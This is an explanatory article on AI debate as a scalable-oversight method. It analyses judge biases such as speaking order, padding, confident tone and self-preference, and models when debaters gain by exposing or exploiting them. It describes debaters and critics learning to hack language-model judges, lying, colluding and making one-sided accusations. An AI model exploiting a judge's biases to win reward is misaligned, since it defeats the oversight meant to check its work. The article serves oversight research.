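# Judge biases that both sides of an AI debate can exploit and neither gains by exposing

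## How AI debate rewards its debaters, and what it expects an opponent to expose

AI debate is a method for supervising and training AI systems in which two models argue over a question before a judge, and each earns reward when the judge rules in its favor. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can check the work of systems more capable than themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues for a rival method but still calls debate the leading protocol of its kind.

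Debate is needed when a person cannot judge a system's work directly. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one, and can reward the robot accordingly. But the same person may miss a mistake in a long proof. A second system could point out the mistake. Its criticism may also be wrong, so the first system should be free to answer, and so on until the dispute comes down to something the person can settle.

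### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version of the game, two debaters, which are models rewarded for persuading, see a question and each state an answer. Their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater aims only to maximize its chance of winning.

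Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of choosing a holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob, the second, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of either point beforehand, or to hear every argument for each place, because each debater has a reason to raise the one point that defeats the other's case.

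The proposal rests on a single claim about this game, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this claim as an empirical one. If it holds, a debater who lies tends to lose to one who exposes the lie, and training that rewards winning should push both towards telling the truth persuasively. Irving and colleagues hope for honesty at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that truthful arguments need a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and that human cognitive biases leave it uncertain whether they have one.

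The mathematics behind the proposal treats the judge as a fixed procedure H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. In a debate of two moves, Alice wins if there is some statement x such that H(q, x, y) returns yes for every reply y that Bob could make. Longer debates alternate more of these "some" and "every" steps. With enough of them, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, while H only has to run quickly. However, the proof uses an H chosen to suit the problem. With a faulty H, the same perfect play would arrive at whatever answer H accepts against every reply.

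A small experiment in the 2018 paper hints at this. Two players, one honest and one lying, argued over which handwritten digit a picture showed by revealing one bright pixel per turn to an image classifier that served as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. The liar's remaining wins clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the errors with random pixels were more scattered. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this, because the honest player could never show a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. Strategic pixel choices made the verdicts much more accurate, but they also led the liar to the cases where this judge was easiest to fool. Neither player could point out this weakness, because they could only reveal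 pixels.

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters through self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from both roles, much as Go programs have learned by playing themselves. Self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute.

### Equal roles and unequal roles

In the two-answer protocol, the debaters have equal roles. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two language models the same story and assigned each a different answer to a question about it. The models had nearly identical prompts and wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per round. A judge who could not read the story then picked an answer. Unlike the original game, in which both debaters may defend the same answer, assigning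 sides guarantees a disagreement. It also lets the experimenters swap the sides and average the results.

In the critic protocol, one side proposes an answer and the other attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this protocol at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob reads the solution and writes a critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. A longer version gives Alice a rebuttal. Bob moves second, so he can fit his attack to what Alice wrote.

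The two roles also have different purposes. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) explain that they keep only Alice's first response at deployment. Bob's role is to put pressure on that response. They want Bob to argue like a highly motivated attorney and accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice's answers are correct and aligned.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic first decides whether it agrees with the proposed answer, then argues for that view. When it agrees, both debaters can win. The reward, rather than the debate format, therefore determines how far the debaters are rivals.

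### What a constant-sum reward pays for

Kenton and colleagues took eight independent votes from the judge on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes for Alice, and Bob's was the rest.

| Votes for Alice | Votes for Bob | Alice's reward | Bob's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

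A game is constant-sum if its rewards add to a fixed total, and zero-sum if that total is zero. Subtracting one half from every reward in the table makes the game zero-sum without changing any debater's best move. The rewards in the six-to-two debate, for example, become 0.25 and −0.25. In either version, Bob can gain only by taking votes from Alice. A statement that leaves the vote at six to two doesn't change either debater's reward, however much the judge learns from it.

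In practice, the debaters' combined reward can fall slightly. Kenton and colleagues also deducted reward for critiques and rebuttals that went over a word limit and for responses in the wrong format, and they did not give the deducted reward to the opponent.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so two debaters with a shared interest could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. The protection against false statements comes from an opponent who gains by exposing them.

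In self-play, the two debaters still compete even though a single model plays both sides. In the training that Kenton and colleagues describe, roughly half of each batch teaches the model to play Alice and half teaches it to play Bob. The procedure picks one turn of a debate, holds everything before it fixed, and samples several alternative versions of that turn. Each version earns the reward of the role it was written for. Since the two rewards from a verdict add to one, the model cannot raise both at once.

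### Language models as judges

In the 2018 proposal, the judge was a person, but Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short and suggested training models to predict the human verdict. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so such a model could be weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues instead used a publicly available language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. It was smaller than the model being trained, and they never updated it.

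Brown-Cohen and Kenton give two reasons for the change. Many tasks, such as good writing or open-ended research, have no automatic check. And a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes), far more than people can assess at the speed of training. Elasky and colleagues add that human labels are expensive and usually collected beforehand, so they increasingly describe the output of an older version of the model.

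Judges of this kind are at work well outside debate. In rubric-based training a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and the score becomes the reward. The price, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is a strong dependency on the quality of that scoring. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that work in this line consistently treats the judge as a fixed detail of implementation, usually a single model. Commercial developers use such graders too. Redwood Research (2026), in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, describes language models that read transcripts and produce scores for the training of recent OpenAI models. (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

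A simple equation separates the ways in which these scores go wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

When a developer averages eight votes, much of the noise cancels out because it has no fixed direction, but bias remains because it pushes every vote the same way. A *judge bias* is a systematic effect on the verdict from something that is not evidence about the answer, such as speaking order, length, a confident tone or similarity to the judge's own writing. *Judge hacking* means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors rather than by being right. In the equation, this raises the score by increasing the bias term, whatever happens to true quality.

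Training gives a model many chances to find such errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a model trained alone against a language-model judge learned to hack it in every setup they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. In debate, the opponent is meant to prevent it.

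### Flaws in an argument and flaws in the judge

Whether an opponent can be relied on to expose a flaw depends on where the flaw lies. Suppose two debaters disagree about which of two trains reaches a town first. Alice says the 9:40 train takes 95 minutes and arrives at 11:05, ahead of its rival, which is due at 11:10. Bob points out that 95 minutes after 9:40 is 11:15. The mistake hurts only Alice. Once the judge sees it, votes move from Alice to Bob, so Bob is rewarded for leaving the judge better informed. The 2018 proposal depends on exchanges like this one.

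Now suppose that the timetable is harder to read, neither debater has made an obvious mistake, and the judge tends to favour longer statements. Both debaters have padded theirs to the length limit. Bob could say that length is swaying the verdict and that the judge should ignore it on both sides. That would be true and useful, but the judge had this bias before the debate began, and it has been helping Bob as well as Alice.

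Bob's remark is a *warning*, a debater's statement that the judge has a bias and should correct for it on both sides. If Bob had instead said that Alice was padding to sway the judge, without mentioning Bob's own padding, the remark would have been an *accusation*, a statement that the opponent is exploiting a bias and that the judge should discount the opponent's case for it. *Flagging* a bias means making either a warning or an accusation.

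Early papers on debate expected opponents to expose some attempts to mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues argue that if one debater tries to manipulate the judge's mind directly, the other can win by pointing out the attempt. They would also instruct judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater reveals. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, go further and list "pointing out biases which might mislead the judge" among the things a debater may say. They think a biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias could produce unbiased debates. They also warn that a judge who is content with a bias would reward debaters for appealing to it, and debate would then make the bias worse.

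One example is about hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan had earlier sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers under names that sounded either white or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a response. Irving and Askell ask what would happen if two debaters argued over whether to call an applicant back. An argument that relied on the name might look plainly racist, and at least some judges would turn against it.

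That hope is plausible, but it relies on a bias that favours one answer, which gives the debater arguing for the other answer a reason to expose it. Likewise, in the example of the manipulated judge, only Alice is manipulating, so her opponent gains by pointing it out. In the example of the padded argument about trains, the bias puts neither debater at a disadvantage, so neither has that reason to expose it.

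Theoretical work on debate has also come to treat the judge's errors as a separate problem from bad arguments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate and tries to address it through the design of the protocol. If the judge is reliably wrong about certain questions, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions. The post suggests letting Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule the judge's answers on a limited share of questions. If both play ideally, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. This still relies on Bob to act against the judge's errors, but Bob does so to beat Alice and doesn't have to persuade the judge that it is wrong.

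A debater has a reason to expose an opponent's bad argument, because any votes the opponent loses go to the debater. But when both debaters can exploit the same bias in the judge, neither may have a reason to tell the judge about it.

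## Which judge biases are open to both debaters equally

A *symmetric bias* is a judge bias that both debaters can exploit to the same extent and with the same effort. This requires that both can produce whatever the judge responds to. Either debater can write a longer statement, for example, but neither can choose to speak first, because the protocol sets the speaking order.

A rough formula helps to test for symmetry:

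leaning towards Alice = (E_A − E_B) + k × (F_A − F_B)

E_A and E_B are the strength of each side's evidence, and F_A and F_B are how much of some irrelevant feature, such as extra words, each side's text contains. k is the judge's sensitivity to that feature, positive if the judge rewards it and negative if the judge punishes it. The leaning is in log-odds, so zero means an even chance for both sides. If both debaters use the feature to the same degree, the last term is zero and only the evidence counts. The formula assumes the feature affects a bad argument as much as a good one, which may not be true.

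### Speaking order

Position bias is a tendency to favour an argument because of where it appears in the transcript. Researchers usually measure it with a *swap test*, judging the same debate again with the order reversed.

Researchers have known about this bias for about as long as they have used language models as judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) begins its history of judge biases with Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. Zheng and colleagues described judges that favoured answers because of their position or length, and judges that favoured their own answers.

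In 2024, Khan and colleagues found position bias in debate judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the most, while human judges had very little. They reported that in 25% of cases, GPT-4-Turbo reversed its decision when the arguments were swapped, yet stayed more than 98% confident. To deal with the bias, they had every debate judged in both orders. They didn't need to rerun the debates to do this, because the debaters wrote simultaneously and never saw the labels A and B, so either argument could go first.

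The order of the answers affects newer judges much less. Lukassen and colleagues had seven language models judge 439 pairs of answers, then swapped the answers in each pair. They also repeated the original prompts to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% after a repetition, and they attribute the difference of 6 percentage points to order. This order effect ranged from 1 to 6 points for the five judges from 2026. It was 21 points for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both favoured the answer they read first.

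*Judging the Judges* reports an even smaller effect, but with an easier test. Five judges compared pairs of identical answers, and each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. No judge scored above 0.04, including GPT-4o. But the judges could declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict on two identical texts. Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and made the judge choose. This difference probably explains why GPT-4o looks unbiased in one test and strongly biased in the other.

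A judge whose average preference for either position is near zero can still give verdicts that depend on order. For example, if a judge always picks the first answer in 10 of 100 pairs and always picks the second in another 10, its average preference is zero, but order decides 20 verdicts. *Judging the Judges* tested real answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Ties made up 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons, though the judge may have declared some of them ties in both orders. The paper also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges always chose answer A on pairwise tasks.

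Position bias is also strong in typed decision models, a newer and cheaper type of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Lukassen and colleagues estimate that a typical language-model judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict, so typed decision models could appeal to anyone who needs verdicts in bulk for training. Position bias changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100 in each of the eight models they tested, although every prompt told the judge to ignore order. Five of the eight favoured the second position.

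Cues flipped close verdicts more often than confident ones. Across most of the tests, they flipped 30% of the verdicts that a typed model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Close verdicts are probably common in self-play, because the debaters are evenly matched. Even when a verdict stayed the same, its probability often moved by more than 0.10, and a developer who uses that probability as a reward would train on the difference.

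Within a single debate, position bias is never symmetric. One debater is first and the other is second, so the gap in the formula is fixed and neither can close it. Random ordering makes the game fair only over many debates, but judging both orders and averaging the results makes a single debate fair too. The debaters may not know which of them the order favours. Khan and colleagues showed each debater a transcript with its own arguments first, so neither could tell where its arguments would appear in the judge's copy.

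### Length

A judge has a verbosity preference if it favours longer text even when the extra words add nothing. Khan and colleagues noticed the problem when a method for revising arguments raised the win rate but also made the arguments longer, so they couldn't tell whether the revisions or the extra length had helped. They then ran a tournament with debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the debaters' Elo ratings, a skill score based on wins and losses, rose with length. From then on they asked for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

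That tournament did not hold content fixed, since a 300-word argument has room for more quotations. *Judging the Judges* separates length from content with 50 pairs in which one answer is about 2.8 times as long as the other but contains no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

- Claude Sonnet 4: −0.12
- GPT-4o: −0.04
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: +0.24
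- Gemini 2.5 Pro: +0.40
- Llama 3.3-70B: +0.44

With only 50 pairs, Claude's preference for brevity is a difference of six verdicts, while Llama's preference for length is a difference of 22. A control compared complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges that prefer padding can therefore still detect missing content.

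Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 penalize padding. They used 500 pairs in which one answer was clearer and more coherent than the other, and added redundant sentences to either the worse answer or the better one. The table shows how much this changed the padded answer's share of verdicts, in percentage points.

| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
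|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

Padding the worse answer seems to have almost no effect on the newer judges' choices, but that answer had few votes to lose, because these judges already chose the better answer in 94% to 98% of these pairs without padding. CALM, the benchmark that supplied the test, padded only the worse answer, so it would have made these judges look nearly immune to padding.

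The judges may be partly right to mark down longer answers, because redundant sentences make an answer harder to follow. But the prompt told them not to let length influence them, and a debater who trains against a judge that penalises length will learn to be brief whatever the judge's reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer answers in one test and Gemini 3.8 Flash marked them down in the other, so a debater has to learn its particular judge's preference and can't reliably infer it from the model family.

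Both debaters can exploit a judge's length preference equally when they have the same word limit and number of turns. They can fill the limit if the judge likes long statements, or cut if the judge likes short ones. But a judge who favours brevity may still penalise honest refutation more than error, because asserting a false step in a proof can take a line, while showing why it is false takes a paragraph.

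It is also unclear whether the effects of equal padding cancel out. Lukassen and colleagues padded one answer at a time, so they did not test how a judge responds when both are too long. If padding hides a good argument more than a bad one, it hurts the debater with the better case more, even though both had the same opportunity to pad.

Both debaters can also choose how to format their arguments, and formatting can matter more than length. In *Judging the Judges*, all five judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, by margins from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

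### Confident tone

A judge has a bias towards confident tone if it favours a claim because of how certain the wording sounds. To measure this, an experimenter changes the expressions of certainty and keeps the claim the same. Few tests do exactly that, so there is less evidence for this bias than for those involving order or length.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. It made one of two candidate answers more assertive and recorded how far the judge's verdicts moved towards it. The probability shifted by about 0.04 to 0.11 with an ordinary judging prompt, depending on the model, and by almost nothing to 0.14 with other prompts. The size of the bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge. In the training that Kenton and colleagues describe, the judge votes eight times on each debate, so a shift of 0.11 would change nearly one vote on average.

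*JudgeProfile* (2026) found a similar pattern in correlations between attributes of answers and judges' preferences. Judges preferred the more assertive answer 64.9% of the time and the more verbose one 58.7% of the time. But they preferred the answer with more qualifications almost as often as the more assertive one, at 64.6%, and even preferred the one with more hedging slightly more often than not, at 54.3%. A good answer can be both firm about well-supported claims and careful about uncertain ones, so these figures can't separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

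*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) summarises other research as showing that judges penalise expressions of uncertainty. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a small Llama model scoring job interview answers gave a 1 to a candidate who said "I try to take it constructively" about feedback from teammates. The paper suggests that the judge took the tentative phrase as a lack of confidence. However, the judge's explanation was that the answer lacked detail, and the answer was only a sentence long, so single cases like this are weak evidence.

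Sounding confident affects judges differently from sounding emotional or citing authorities. When Lukassen and colleagues had the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, its share of verdicts fell by 55 to 77 percentage points with the 2026 judges, though the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered its share by 32 to 39 points. A debater trained against these judges would probably learn to write plainly and sound calm and certain.

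Human judges respond to certainty as well. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how much native speakers rely on generated answers that express different degrees of certainty. It also found that the certainty a model expresses varies by language. In English, 96% of GPT-4o's answers contained moderate or strong expressions of certainty, while in Japanese, 59% of the phrases expressing a degree of certainty weakened the claim.

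Tone and polish may sway a judge more when it has little other evidence. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested an extreme case with 26 models that can read both images and text. Each model scored, from 1 to 10, an answer to a question about an image, then scored the same answer with the question and image removed. A careful judge should give the second a very low score, because it has nothing to check the answer against.

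Lee and colleagues report the share of the possible drop that occurred, so a fall from 6 to 5, when a fall to 1 was possible, counts as 0.2. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.20, while Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning reached 0.92 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.99. Their benchmark does not involve debates or vary the tone, but it shows that some capable judges reward a fluent answer almost regardless of evidence. In debates like those of Khan and colleagues, where the judge cannot read the story, both debaters can argue fluently.

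Both debaters can use a confident tone, since a sentence can sound certain without being longer. They may also do so without much encouragement. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), language models estimated their own chance of winning at about 73% on average, although the two sides' chances must average 50%. These estimates measure belief rather than wording, but a debater who expects to win has little reason to hedge.

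The bias toward a confident tone is symmetric by the definition above, but it still favors the debater with the weaker case. Suppose honest wording would put Alice, who has good evidence, at 8 on a ten-point scale of certainty and Bob, who has weak evidence, at 4. If both write at 10, Bob gains six points of apparent certainty and Alice gains only two. Their tone is now the same, so the judge has lost a useful sign of who has better evidence.

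### Resemblance to the judge's own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or text like its own. Measuring it requires comparing how the judge rates its own text and another model's text of the same quality. This is difficult because two models rarely write equally good answers, so a judge may prefer its own answer because it is better.

*Judging the Judges* first used 50 pairs of answers from Gemini and Claude, then added 100 pairs covering the model families of all five judges. On the original pairs, judges varied in their preferences between families and did not consistently favour their own. The paper warns that answers written independently may differ in accuracy or completeness. It also cites Yang and colleagues (2026), who find that self-preference is not strongly related to a judge's capability. If so, developers can't expect self-preference to fade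 as judges improve, as position bias seems to have done.

A judge might recognise a model by its name or by its style. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of names by attributing the worse answer to a strong current model and the better one to an old, weak model. The labels changed only 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance in the 2026 judges. This tested the effect of reputation, but a judge could prefer a familiar style without seeing any label, so removing names from a transcript would not remove that preference.

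In self-play, the same model writes for both sides, so a judge's preference for text from its own model favors neither debater. Khan and colleagues concluded for this reason that self-preference was not an issue in their self-play debates. They also ran a tournament between 20 debaters built on four different models. Changing the judge altered some of the rankings, but they saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly.

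A bias may not be equally open to both debaters when they come from different model families. If a Gemini judge favoured Gemini's style, a Gemini debater would benefit without trying, while a Claude debater would first have to learn to imitate that style. The developer who picks the models decides which side has this advantage. Lee and colleagues note that judges can also favour models similar to themselves, so a debater from the judge's wider family might benefit too.

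### When the roles are unequal

Debaters can exploit a judge's biases about length and tone equally only if they have equal roles, which they don't in the critic protocol. Alice's solution has to include a worked answer, while Bob's open-ended critique only has to persuade the judge. Without a rebuttal, Bob also speaks last, so Alice can't answer a confident but false objection.

Suppose a judge favours length, and every 50 extra words shift the log-odds by 0.1 towards the debater who adds them. If Alice and Bob are level on evidence and both add 200 words, Alice's chance of winning stays at 50%. If only Bob can add them, the log-odds shift by 0.4 towards him, and Alice's chance falls to about 40%. The judge and the evidence are the same in both cases, but the bias is no longer symmetric when only one side can use it. Some critics have exploited length in this way during training.

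A word limit on the critique reduces the imbalance. A rebuttal gives Alice an open-ended turn too, but it also gives her the last word. If the judge gives too much weight to what it read most recently, the advantage moves from Bob to Alice.

The measurements of position bias above compare independent answers, so they don't establish how large a last-speaker advantage is. In a debate, the last speaker has read the opponent's case, and the opponent may not get to respond. A swap test doesn't work here because Bob's critique refers to Alice's solution, and reversing the order would put his objections before the solution. An experimenter would have to run a new debate with the roles exchanged, and then the arguments would change too. Khan and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write at the same time.

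Letting one model play both roles in turn doesn't restore the symmetry. Over a training run, the model has the critic's advantage as often as it faces it. But within each debate the judge is still too hard or too easy on Alice, and Alice's first response is what Brown-Cohen and Kenton intend to keep at deployment.

The table lists who controls each bias and, in the last column, whether a judge or the developer running it can find out that the bias affected a particular verdict.

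| Bias | Who controls it | When it is symmetric | Whether the judge can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | The protocol | Only when the judge hears both orders and averages the verdicts | Yes, with a swap test, if the debaters wrote simultaneously |
| Length | Each debater, within the word limit | When both have the same word limit and the same number of turns | Partly: counting words is easy, but seeing their effect takes a second verdict on trimmed text |
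| Confident tone | Each debater | When both have open-ended turns, though the weaker case may gain more | With difficulty: it takes a second verdict on reworded text with the same claims |
| Self-preference | The developer, by choosing the models | When one model plays both sides | Not from one debate: it takes text of equal quality from other models |
| Last word | The protocol | When both debaters write their final statements at the same time | Not with a swap test: it takes a new debate with the roles exchanged |

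## Why exposing a shared bias does not pay, and when it does

Whether a debater gains by telling the judge about a bias depends mainly on how unequally the two sides use it. If they use it equally, a warning hurts both equally, and the debater who gives it has fewer words left for evidence. A small model shows when this reasoning holds.

### A model of the debater's choice

The model is an original illustration with made-up numbers. It extends the rough formula for symmetry given earlier:

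log-odds for Alice = t + b × (x_A − x_B)

t is Alice's edge in evidence, and b is the strength of the bias, which the earlier formula called k. x_A and x_B measure how fully Alice and Bob use the bias, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the rules allow). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of Alice's chance of winning to Bob's. She wins 62% of the time at log-odds of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 88% at 2. If the judge penalizes the feature, as many newer judges penalize padding, x can measure brevity instead.

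A warning shrinks b by a fraction c, to b × (1 − c), for both debaters. It also lowers the speaker's log-odds by k, because the speaker gives up some evidence to make room for the warning.

Researchers already use equations of this form to correct chatbot rankings for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. They fitted a logistic regression to the verdicts, with one term for the difference between the two models, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a similar correction, which divides the difference in length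 by the combined length of the two answers.

The results of Dubois and colleagues also indicate how large b can be. When they asked the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, a span of 1.8 in log-odds. Correcting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. A value of 1 for b is therefore realistic for a judge of that generation, although some of the span may reflect useful detail in the longer answers. The correction estimates the win rate for answers of equal length, a condition that two debaters actually create when they both write up to the word limit.

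Theoretical work supports treating the evidence as a single number. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a debate in which each argument reveals one fact about the world. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, a judge who reasons correctly adds up their strengths, measured in log-odds.

Their model also helps to explain the cost k. Each debater has a limited number of turns and does best to present its strongest arguments, so a warning that takes up a turn replaces the weakest argument the debater would have used. Suppose Bob's arguments are worth 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Then k is 0.1 if he has four turns, 0.4 if he has two, and zero if he has run out of relevant arguments.

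Exposing a bias can also hurt an honest debater much more. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate with N turns per side reaches the truth on any question that depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If the question depends on one more fact, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. An honest debater who needs every turn to reveal facts therefore can't warn the judge about a bias without leaving one out.

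Word limits have a similar effect in practice. Kenton and colleagues tried limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 and 150 words because the critic was exploiting the judge's preference for length. They acknowledge that such limits can keep the critic from saying enough. A 20-word warning would use two fifths of the shortest limit, so a rule that restrains one bias can leave less room to warn about the others.

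### Warning the judge about both sides

Let t = 0.5, b = 1, c = 0.5 and k = 0.1. Alice has slightly better evidence, and a warning halves the bias. Alice uses the bias fully in every row of the table, while Bob's play varies.

| Bob's play | Log-odds for Alice | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the bias and stays silent | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Exploits it and warns | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 65% | 35% |
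| Abstains and stays silent | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| Abstains and warns | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 75% | 25% |
| Exploits it and accuses Alice, and the judge believes him | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Exploits it and accuses Alice, and she also accuses him | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

When both debaters exploit the bias, its effects cancel out and Alice wins 62% of the time, as she would before an unbiased judge. If Bob then adds a warning, the judge halves the difference between the two sides' gains from the bias, but that difference is already zero. Because Bob gave up some evidence to make the warning, Alice's chance of winning rises to 65%.

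Bob does even worse if he neither exploits the bias nor warns the judge about it, which gives Alice an 82% chance of winning. A warning lowers her chance to 75%, but that recovers only part of what he lost by not exploiting the bias.

A general rule follows from comparing Bob's position with and without the warning. Without it, the log-odds for Alice are t + b(x_A − x_B). With it, they are t + b(1 − c)(x_A − x_B) + k. The second figure is lower, and so better for Bob, when

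b × c × (x_A − x_B) > k.

The left side is the part of Alice's advantage that the warning removes, and the right side is what Bob loses by giving it. With the numbers above, Bob gains from a warning only if Alice's use of the bias exceeds his by more than 0.2. Suppose he can use the bias only half as much as she can. A warning then cuts her chance of winning from 73% to 70%. Matching her use of the bias would cut it to 62%, so Bob should warn the judge only if he can't match her.

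In the critic protocol, Bob has more freedom to exploit length and tone, so Alice may gain by warning the judge about them. In the two-move version, she would have to give that warning before Bob had written anything, whereas a rebuttal lets her respond to what he actually wrote. A debater from one model family may also gain by warning a judge that favours the style of another.

Bob could also try to abstain and turn the judge against the feature that Alice is using. Suppose both debaters can use the bias to the same degree x. If Bob exploits it silently, the log-odds for Alice are t. If he abstains and warns, they are t + b(1 − c)x + k. This is lower than t only when

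c > 1 + k / (b × x),

which comes to 1.1 with the numbers above. A judge who corrects perfectly for the bias has c = 1. Bob therefore gains only if the judge overcorrects and starts to count the feature against whoever used it. If c were 1.5, for example, abstaining and warning would reduce Alice's chance from 62% to 52%.

How far a judge corrects for an exposed bias depends partly on its instructions. *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) considers a judge that votes for the side most likely to be right. Such a judge doesn't rule for Bob just because he caught Alice in a lie, since that doesn't show that his own answer is correct. It would also have no reason to push c above 1. Irving and colleagues would instead have judges punish misleading behaviour once an opponent reveals it, which could push c above 1 and so give Bob a reason to abstain and warn. But the judge would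 then be biased in the opposite direction, and debaters would learn to avoid the feature even where it helps, as length can in a refutation.

If c is below 1, Bob does better by exploiting the bias fully and not warning the judge than by any mixture of restraint and warnings, whatever Alice does. The same is true for Alice.

### Accusing only the opponent

An accusation can help a debater more than a warning because the debater asks the judge to discount only the other side. In the fifth row of the table, Bob keeps using the bias but persuades the judge to halve the effect of Alice's use. Her chance of winning falls to 52%, Bob's best result. The accusation also leaves the judge worse informed, because Bob is still using the bias himself.

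Alice can also accuse Bob, and if only she does so, her chance rises to 71%. Each debater therefore does better by accusing, whether or not the other does, provided that the judge believes the accusation. When both accuse, Alice's chance returns to 62%. The judge discounts the bias on both sides, as it would after a warning, but each debater has given up some evidence to make the accusation.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate, about whether a debater is arguing fairly, as one way to detect manipulation or collusion, but they caution that it may be harder to judge than the original question. If both debaters are exploiting the same bias in the judge, neither gains by arguing that they are, and the judge of the second debate may have that bias too.

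### When the bias drowns out the evidence

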